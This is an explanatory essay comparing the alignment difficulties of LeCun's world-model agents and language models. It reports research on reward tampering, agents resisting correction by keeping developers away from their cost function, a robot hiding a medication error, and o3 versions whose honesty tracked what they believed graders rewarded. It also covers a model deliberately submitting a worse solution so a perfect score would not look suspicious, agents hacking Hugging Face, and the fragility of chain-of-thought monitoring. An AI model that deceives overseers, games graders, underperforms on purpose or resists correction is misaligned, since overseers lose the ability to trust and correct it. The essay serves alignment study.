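### Hunger, pain and curiosity

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) applied instrumental convergence to the drives that LeCun's paper lists. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to worry that people might not recharge it, so it could charm them into doing so or arrange to recharge itself without asking permission. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to control anyone who might hurt it or fail to protect it. An agent with a drive for new experiences has a reason to escape people who give it nothing interesting to do.

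Robot vacuum cleaners already return to their chargers without threatening anyone, so the drive is harmless in a machine that can't plan around people, but Byrnes is writing about machines that can.

Engineers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential for the agent to work. LeCun includes it so that the world model trains on varied situations. Even an agent with none of the three drives would have reasons to gain resources and stay switched on if it had a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell.

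Another suggestion is to treat the machines well, since people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be good colleagues. Byrnes replies that people have other drives, including kindness and a wish to follow norms. A sociopath also feels hunger and pain, but doesn't become kind when treated kindly and cooperates only while it is useful to do so.

So the design depends on the drives that are meant to produce kindness. LeCun describes them in a few sentence fragments, and Byrnes had to guess how engineers would implement them. In his version, people watch recordings of the robot's early behaviour and answer five questions about each frame on a scale of 1 to 10. A neural network learns to predict a weighted total of their answers for new frames. Engineers then freeze this network and put it in the intrinsic cost, where a high predicted total lowers the cost.

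The table compares Byrnes's scores for people on an endless heroin drip, who keep thanking the robot for it, with invented scores for a family dinner. All questions have equal weight.

| Question | Family dinner | Drugged people strapped to beds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | 8 | 10 |
| Are people nearby experiencing joy? | 7 | 10 |
| Is the robot in human company? | 10 | 10 |
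| Is someone praising it? | 2 | 10 |
| Is someone in pain? (subtracted) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 40 |

Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise. He does not claim that the robot would actually start buying straps and heroin. He points out that he knows heroin would feel good and isn't trying to get any. Adding a question about consent would deal with this example, but the robot's search could then find another situation that did well on all six questions.

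The network must also score situations unlike anything in its training data. Byrnes imagines a robot that gets a good score from watching films of happy people and so begins to make its own. While adjusting the picture, it discovers a strange texture that the network scores higher than any real person, which gives the robot a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

Bengio had raised a similar difficulty in 2019. LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, somewhat like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network makes fake images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the method doesn't work if the discriminator stays fixed, because the image-maker settles on one kind of image that passes as real. Rewarding variety can counteract this. A fixed score for human happiness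 has the same weakness as a fixed discriminator.

A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes in the agent's internal summary instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the scoring errors less bad, but it makes the labels harder to get right, because the summary includes the agent's interpretation of a scene, which people can't easily read.

It also creates a conflict inside the design, because the encoder that produces the summary keeps learning while the intrinsic cost must never change. Suppose that when engineers freeze the cost, the 40th number in the summary tracks whether someone is smiling. If after a year of learning that number tracks how bright the room is instead, the frozen cost will reward the agent for switching on lights. Engineers can freeze the encoder too, as the V-JEPA 2 team did, but then the agent can't learn new ways to describe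 the world. Roman Leventov, another reader, suggested letting the higher levels of the world model change only very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and the cost module could keep up.

### A wrong cost and a wrong critic

Outer misalignment means the cost function gives a low cost to things its designers don't want, as with the drugged patients. Inner misalignment means what the agent has learned departs from its cost function. In LeCun's design this can happen in the critic, the network that estimates the intrinsic cost beyond the end of the plan.

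Researchers don't yet know how wrong a cost function can be before it becomes dangerous. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* includes the question of how similar two goals must be for an AI that maximizes one to do well on the other.

Even a perfect intrinsic cost would leave the critic to get right. LeCun's simplest training rule for the critic is to minimize

‖IC(s at a later time) − TC(s now)‖²

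over states in the agent's memory. IC is the fixed intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate. The rule makes the critic accurate about the kinds of situation that have already occurred.

Suppose a household robot has given someone the wrong pills. Its plans cover only the next ten minutes, but the harm will come tomorrow. In the past, people who praised the robot were nearly always well later, so its critic, which estimates later costs, has learned to predict low costs after praise and high costs after complaints.

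| Plan | Cost in the next ten minutes | Critic's estimate of later cost | Total the robot compares | Real later cost | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Hide it | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 32 |

The robot hides its mistake, even though the intrinsic cost is perfect and nobody has tampered with it. Tomorrow the intrinsic cost will rise to 30, and the critic will learn from that. LeCun relies on this kind of correction, but it can't help with an irreversible action, because the critic would have to be right before it had seen an example.

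The planner makes this worse, for the same reason that it finds errors in the world model. A highly capable agent can consider plans that would change the world in ways unlike anything in its memory, such as by using a new technology. If the critic wrongly gives one of these plans a very low cost, the search will tend to select it. As Byrnes says, the agent will see the plan as a brilliant solution, even though people would see it as exploiting an error.

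LeCun's design has an advantage over agents that choose actions only by a learned estimate of reward. A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) asked why anyone with a perfect formula for an AI's motives would train the AI on it when they could put it directly into the planner. LeCun's planner does apply the intrinsic cost directly to every state it predicts. The agent relies on the critic only for the future beyond those states, so planning further ahead would make it less dependent on the critic. But the world model's errors build up over a longer plan.

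Other learned parts can also fail to follow the cost function. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay noted that the actor might not learn to minimize the critic's estimate and might pursue something else. Some researchers also worry that a world model could develop a hidden planner with its own goals. Byrnes thinks such a planner is unlikely in agents of this type and that designers could guard against it. In the failure he considers central, every module works as designed and the resulting plan is still disastrous.

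### Agents that interfere with their own reward

A capable planner might also find that the easiest way to improve its score is to interfere with the scoring. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) used causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to do this. They distinguish changing the program that calculates the reward from corrupting the information the program receives.

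An agent that maximizes the reward it will actually receive has a reason to rewrite its reward program to always give the highest score. An agent that judges possible futures by its present reward function has no such reason, because that function doesn't count the high scores a rewritten program would produce. LeCun's planner is the second kind. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that the planner's cost function is known, so the planner can calculate future costs without acting first.

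The same feature can also give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose a robot's cost function makes it bring coffee, and its developers intend to change the function tomorrow so that it brings tea. The present function assigns a high cost to a future in which the robot brings tea, so the robot can lower its expected cost by keeping the developers away from the program. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such reason if it plans as though its function will never change. But this makes its plans worse, because the function may in fact change. For example, the agent might begin a week of work that tomorrow's function will make it abandon.

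Corrupting the information is a problem for JEPA in particular. The V-JEPA 2 planner's cost was just the distance between its predicted summary and the summary of a goal picture. A robot could bring that cost close to zero without touching the cup by holding a print of the goal picture in front of its own camera, though the robot arms in those tests had no print. A better world model might represent the cup as still in its old place behind the print, and Everitt and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. To write such a cost, engineers would need to know how the summary represents those beliefs.

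*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers agents that must learn what their goal is. In one example, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The reward could depend on the state of the world or on what the camera sees, and the agent's experience fits both explanations equally well. The agent can test them by putting a card with a high number in front of the camera. The reward goes up, and from then on the agent gets the most reward by controlling the camera and keeping people away from it.

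The argument depends on several assumptions, so it does not prove that every advanced agent will do this. It assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent would lose little by running the test, that some available series of actions would give it control, and that a much more capable agent will usually win a contest with people if winning is possible.

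Turner objects mainly to treating reward as the agent's goal. He argues that reward during training works more like a setting for how strongly to learn from each example. It strengthens whatever processes produced the action, and those processes may not aim at reward. He applies the same criticism to his own earlier work on power-seeking. The objection is serious for systems whose training only leaves them with habits, but weaker against LeCun's agent, which explicitly searches for the actions with the lowest cost.

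LeCun has a better answer to Cohen and colleagues. In his design, engineers write the intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to guess its goal from a signal. But in 2019 he also said that autonomous AI would need a trainable part in its objective, so its handlers could teach it to behave properly. If the handlers taught the agent during use, it would again be learning its goal from a signal it could interfere with.

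### Attempts at a better cost function

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed repairing LeCun's design by adding an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much kindness contributes to each plan's low cost, compared with motives such as power, resources and curiosity. The normal proportions depend on the level of planning. A robot opening a kitchen cabinet to find a knife is mostly saving energy and looking for information, but its plan for the whole day should depend mostly on making people happy. If self-interest contributes more than normal to a plan, the controller makes the agent think again at a higher level.

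This would help with Byrnes's first group of drives. If kindness normally accounts for 80% of the appeal of a day's plan, a plan to take over the building's power supply might stand out because kindness accounts for only 5% of its appeal. But the heroin plan would pass, because almost all of its appeal comes from the score for human happiness. The controller compares the drives with one another and has no independent way to check whether the score for kindness is right.

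Leventov concedes that the controller might fail or that the robot might tamper with it, and he considers tampering an unsolved problem for the whole design. He also suggests critics that check whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning about other minds, although he doubts that a network could learn these disciplines this way. Byrnes replies that he has no idea what code would do this, even if only one person's opinion of good reasoning mattered. Leventov then proposes training the agent on the outputs of a language model that would act as a good example, so his solution depends on the technology LeCun wants to replace.

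Russell would make the machine uncertain about its objective. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of helping people by 10 units and a 30% chance of harming them by 40. Going ahead has an expected value of 7 − 12 = −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If people can recognize the harmful case and switch the robot off in time, letting them do so is worth 7. An agent that is certain of its cost function has nothing to learn from a person reaching for the switch. Russell's method therefore doesn't fit well with a fixed intrinsic cost, and it depends on people noticing the danger in time.

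Byrnes thinks LeCun's design could lead to kind and controllable AI if someone solved the problem of the intrinsic cost. The system's designers write the basic drives in code and know which part is the world model and which is the critic, even if each contains a trillion numbers that nobody can read. If researchers learned to read the critic, they could compare the agent's motives directly with what they intended, without first needing a perfect cost function.

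His other reason for hope is that people are sometimes kind, so some mechanism in the brain must produce kindness. He considers this argument decent but far from conclusive, because kindness may require a childhood in a human body, among other people and at human speed, which developers can't practically give to a machine.

By December 2025 Byrnes was calling for a discipline devoted to the problem. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he counts himself, LeCun and David Silver among the few researchers who expect AI research to return to agents of this kind. He asks which reward functions, if any, would produce an agent that isn't a ruthless power-seeker, and proposes studying human social instincts to find out. He said he had made some progress but didn't have all the answers, and was still publishing notes on human-like social drives in July 2026.

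In a comment below *We don’t tend to imagine humans directly building superintelligence*, he also discusses a proposal to learn the reward function from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. He calls it hopeless to look for a function that judges an AI's behaviour reliably all the way to superintelligence. That would rule out the frozen happiness score, however many examples people labelled.

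If the problem is this hard, the order in which researchers work matters. In his paper, LeCun calls designing and training the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades, and he discusses the agent's kindness in a few lines. Byrnes would halt everything else in the programme until somebody knew how to write the intrinsic cost. He warns that researchers could otherwise discover, and even publish, a way to build capable machines that don't care about people before anyone knows how to build machines that do.

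## Whether language models are easier to align

Language models became polite and helpful without anyone formally defining kindness. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most models of the time "pretty well aligned". He thought it a close call whether a typical person's values, after long reflection, would be better than those of Claude 3 Opus, his favourite model. He was still very worried about future models.

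If language models are easier to align than world-model agents, LeCun's doubt is bad news, because it shifts probability from the safer design to the more dangerous one. But language models would have to be easier to align at human-level ability, and the good behavior of today's chatbots is only indirect evidence of that.

### Imitation and reward

Byrnes thinks chatbots behave well because of imitative learning. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and this makes it more likely to write the same words in the same context. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". The model also picks up human desires and habits, including ordinary decency, because they shaped what people wrote.

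People learn from one another differently. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding is, but takes it up only if they want to, and they are less likely to want to if they despise the skateboarder. Byrnes also imagines an observer with no social drives who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already want ice cream. If the man looks sad, the observer treats that as just another fact about him.

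A world-model agent would learn about people by watching them. It could watch a million hours of people helping one another and become very good at predicting such behavior without becoming more helpful itself. It chooses actions by searching for ones that score low on its cost function, so it would be kind only if that function favored kindness, and nobody knows how to write such a function.

A formula also leaves out common sense. One Tetris-playing program paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. A language model asked to help make paperclips normally helps the way a person would, because it learned from people who understood such requests.

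Byrnes estimates that imitation explains about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour. To illustrate this, he made up figures for the chance that a model answers correctly when asked for a difficult mathematical proof. The last column converts each improvement into a number of doublings.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof (invented) | Doublings since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
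| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 5 |

Counted this way, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement, so 99% is a rough figure even on his own numbers. Later training looks more important when measured by success rate, because a model that fails 999 times out of 1,000 is of little use and the last two stages make it succeed 300 times as often. But the figures do explain why Byrnes thinks later training mostly selects among habits the model already has, which an agent that never imitated anyone would lack.

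Imitation has its own faults. The training text includes fiction and abuse, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a driving program that learns to copy human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a good copy will too. Rare hazards are a worse problem. Suppose program A copies ordinary driving slightly better than program B, with an average error score 0.01 lower. But when something blocks the road, which happens once in 10,000 moments, A is as likely to hit it as to go around it. The usual scoring rule adds a penalty of about 0.69 each time, which is only 0.00007 when averaged over all moments, so A still gets the better score.

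Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would give each requirement a separate test and limit, so that better imitation on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions. LeCun's guardrails rest on the same principle. His design has an advantage here because a planner with a working condition against collisions would search for a way around an obstacle even if drivers had rarely met one.

### What reinforcement learning changes

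Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did for the first chatbots, and Byrnes expects this to erode the benefits of imitation. He supposes that pretraining gives a model a lot of lasting niceness, a little niceness that would end as soon as the model could gain from betrayal, and plenty of grumpy or incoherent behaviour. If the shares were, for example, 60%, 3% and 37%, training on human feedback might cut the grumpy or incoherent share to 5%. Raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so training would increase both in the same proportion, to about 90.5% and 4.5%, and lasting niceness would still be 20 times as common as the treacherous kind.

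Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to favour treachery. Developers can reduce the effect, for example by fixing tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gives some support to this worry. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that serves its developers.

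The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't state the grader's wishes in the prompt, although that would have been easier, because models sometimes recognized it as a test. One model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

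Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
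|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. When it believed honesty earned rewards, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. Such a model could do very well on an honesty test it expected someone to score.

Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. In a different model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

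The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the main tests involved programming. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a wider family of motives that do well in training and judges it "far from certain" that they will arise. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a particular trick is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to defy them. Højmark and colleagues say this helps only partly.

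After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", Constantin reports. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. Both explanations can be right, because LeCun was explaining how the agents got out and METR was explaining why they tried.

Researchers have begun to work out which traits will spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simple equation for a similar purpose:

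change in L per batch of training = k × g

L is the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the behaviour appears. g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions, using measurements made before reinforcement learning began. A related equation for the reward itself, with k fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79).

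If k × g is 0.01, a cheating habit that starts in 1 of every 1,000 answers will reach half of them after about 690 batches. One that starts in 1 of every 20 will take about 290. The decency a model gets from imitation therefore helps by making the habit rarer at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early advantages grow. But if the rewards favour the habit, making it 50 times rarer at the start only delays it. If they count against it, g is negative and the habit dies out. The equation is also consistent with Byrnes's view of human feedback, since the ratio between lasting and treacherous niceness doesn't change if raters reward both equally.

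Training on varied tasks can also favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for passing one kind of test helps only with that kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. This counts against language models being easier to align, because anyone who wants human-level ability from one will presumably train it on a huge variety of tasks.

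LeCun's world-model agent would avoid one of these uncertainties because it is built to minimize a cost function, whereas developers of a language model have to find out whether training has taught it to pursue a high score. The danger with LeCun's agent is that the cost function could be wrong.

### Readable reasoning and numerical plans

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. On hard tasks a model needs this text as working memory, so a monitor that reads it can catch some bad intentions before the model acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They warned that more reinforcement learning, or new architectures that reason in numbers instead of text, could end it.

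The written reasoning is sometimes very revealing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately handed in a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

At other times the text leaves out important information. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of attempts, but acted to please the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, a model acted to please the grader without writing about it. Anthropic also monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity instead of its words, and in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

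The text may also become harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that reinforcement learning on checkable answers sets no limit on how far written reasoning can drift from normal language, whereas training on worked examples does. In experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of reasoning that developers couldn't draw out of the pretrained model. People would most want a more capable AI for tasks that need such reasoning. Koller also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the model's expected reward. A careful company might accept somewhat worse performance to keep its model's reasoning readable, but its competitors might not.

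A world-model agent plans in long lists of numbers, one for each predicted state, rather than in words. But the planner uses these predicted states and their scores to choose its action, so unlike a chain of thought, they can't be a false account made up to justify the choice. Engineers can save them, see which part of the score decided the action, and check each prediction against what happened.

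The household robot hides its mistake with the pills because its critic has learned to expect low costs after praise. Its records would show that the chosen plan had a total cost of 3 and the best alternative 10, and that the critic accounted for five points of that seven-point difference. Engineers would have to decode the numbers to find out that the chosen plan involved hiding anything. A language model in the same position might write that it had better not mention the pills, or it might write something innocent.

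World-model agents may also become harder to interpret as they improve. LeCun's proposed agent would turn good plans into quick habits, which leave no predictions to inspect. The planner that Hu and colleagues tested succeeded more often when it scored a whole plan at once than when it predicted each state, so robot developers have a reason to give up the step-by-step record of predictions.

Better tools for reading internal activity could help with either design. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 distinguished internally between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When researchers weakened its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward during training. Similar tools might detect a hidden mistake in the robot's numbers, but researchers would first have to learn what those numbers mean. For now, people can learn more about a language model's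 intentions by reading its words.

### Learning after release

Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before release, so safety tests on it stay relevant afterward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that a system able to found a company or a new science couldn't work with frozen parameters. Scientists propose ideas, build on the ones that hold up and correct mistakes, so the next generation learns from better textbooks. A language model can do some of this within one long conversation, but what it works out there doesn't change its parameters. Byrnes expects human-level AI to revise its own knowledge permanently as it works.

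An agent that does this can become dangerous without any change in its goals. Suppose a company tests an accounting agent in January, before the agent has learned any way to move money without approval. By March it has learned how the approval software works, and its easiest plan is to bypass that software. The January test was accurate, but the agent now has an option it didn't have then. Learning can also change the agent's concepts, including the ones its goals depend on.

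Mathematical guarantees about testing have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing it takes to tell whether a system does as well on new requirements as on the ones it was trained on. Their simplest method takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test examples to measure the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, if all scores lie between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the system stays the same throughout, so it wouldn't cover the accounting agent in March.

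If an agent has a 0.1% chance each day of learning something that makes its test results worthless, the chance that this happens within a year is about 31%. If engineers retested it every week and the tests always caught the problem, the agent would have only a 0.7% chance of becoming dangerous between two tests. But good tests take time, and an agent that understood them might behave well until they were over.

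Continual learning also has a safety benefit. A frozen model can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations until its developers train a new version. An agent that keeps learning gets feedback on everything it does, which improves its critic. Byrnes thinks this corrects most errors about what is good or bad, except those that lead to irreversible actions and those the agent avoids discovering. An agent could avoid experiences that would change its goals, including corrections its developers intended, just as people who avoid an addictive drug never find out how much they would want it.

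Either design can keep learning after release or stay fixed. The V-JEPA 2 team froze its encoder, and AI companies would like language models to keep learning as they work. Developers can train a model on its own work, but someone has to select the good work first, or the model will also learn its mistakes. If human-level AI needs continual learning, developers will have to add it to whichever design they use, and language models will lose the benefit of staying as they were when people tested them.

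### Combining the designs

Developers may combine language models with world-model agents rather than choosing one or the other. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt writes that developers can move gradually from language models to systems like MuZero, the game-playing planner, and would probably use language models as components. A hybrid's safety would depend on what its language model does.

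If the language model proposes plans and a planner picks the one with the best score, the risk of picking a harmful plan grows with the number of proposals. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 proposals is harmful but wrongly gets the best score. The planner has a 0.1% chance of picking such a plan from 100 proposals and a 63% chance from 100,000. Most of the decency that the language model learned from people therefore survives a light search but can be lost in a heavy one.

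A language model could instead judge the predicted results. Engineers could then describe what they want in ordinary words, which would help with faults like the endlessly paused game of Tetris. But a strong planner would search for results that the judge scores wrongly, as it would with a network trained to recognize human happiness. Regular human checks on the plans it chose would help, if the planner had to wait for them before acting.

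LeCun would use the language model only to turn the agent's thoughts into words. The model's decency would then affect how the agent talks but not what it plans. People might trust such an agent because it seemed courteous, even though its courtesy would be almost no evidence about its cost function.

### Whether to prefer language models

Since language models have some advantages, developers could try to reach human-level AI with them and avoid the other designs. Byrnes rejects this idea. He doesn't think language models can reach human level, and if they can, he expects them to invent the more dangerous design themselves, unless they are wiser and better at cooperating than people.

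His main reason is that developers would probably get language models to human level by removing whatever makes today's models safe. He expects such systems to depend much more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, and to keep learning after release. The results from o3 show that more reinforcement learning can increase a model's focus on its grader. They don't show that this is unavoidable, because the training run left out safety training, and an attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 did not find it.

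Language models that invent their successor might not pass on their decency to it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that an AI that objects only to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants people to stay alive has a reason to build the same wish into its successor. Byrnes replied that some personal commitments might also carry over, because someone who builds a robot to murder you is still a bad friend. It isn't clear which of these attitudes language models have learned from people.

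Byrnes also thinks language models are too weak to help much in supervising more powerful AI. He wrote this in June 2025, and the mathematical results of late 2026 make it harder to believe. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an AI's motives are good.

Greenblatt, who expects most safety techniques to work on both designs, points out that the earlier move from planners like MuZero to language models caused no great jump in measured performance. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, similarly said in 2023 that he had seen "essentially no changes to the basic paradigm" relevant to alignment in more than ten years. Byrnes finds Christiano's view baffling because he thinks the move from learning by reward to learning by imitation was exactly such a change.

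Their views differ less on how much more dangerous the later design would be. In 2023 Byrnes put c₂, the risk from a later architecture, only a little above c₁, the risk from language models. If Greenblatt is right about hybrids, the two numbers may be even closer, because a language model strong enough to reach human level and a planner built around a language model could be nearly the same system.
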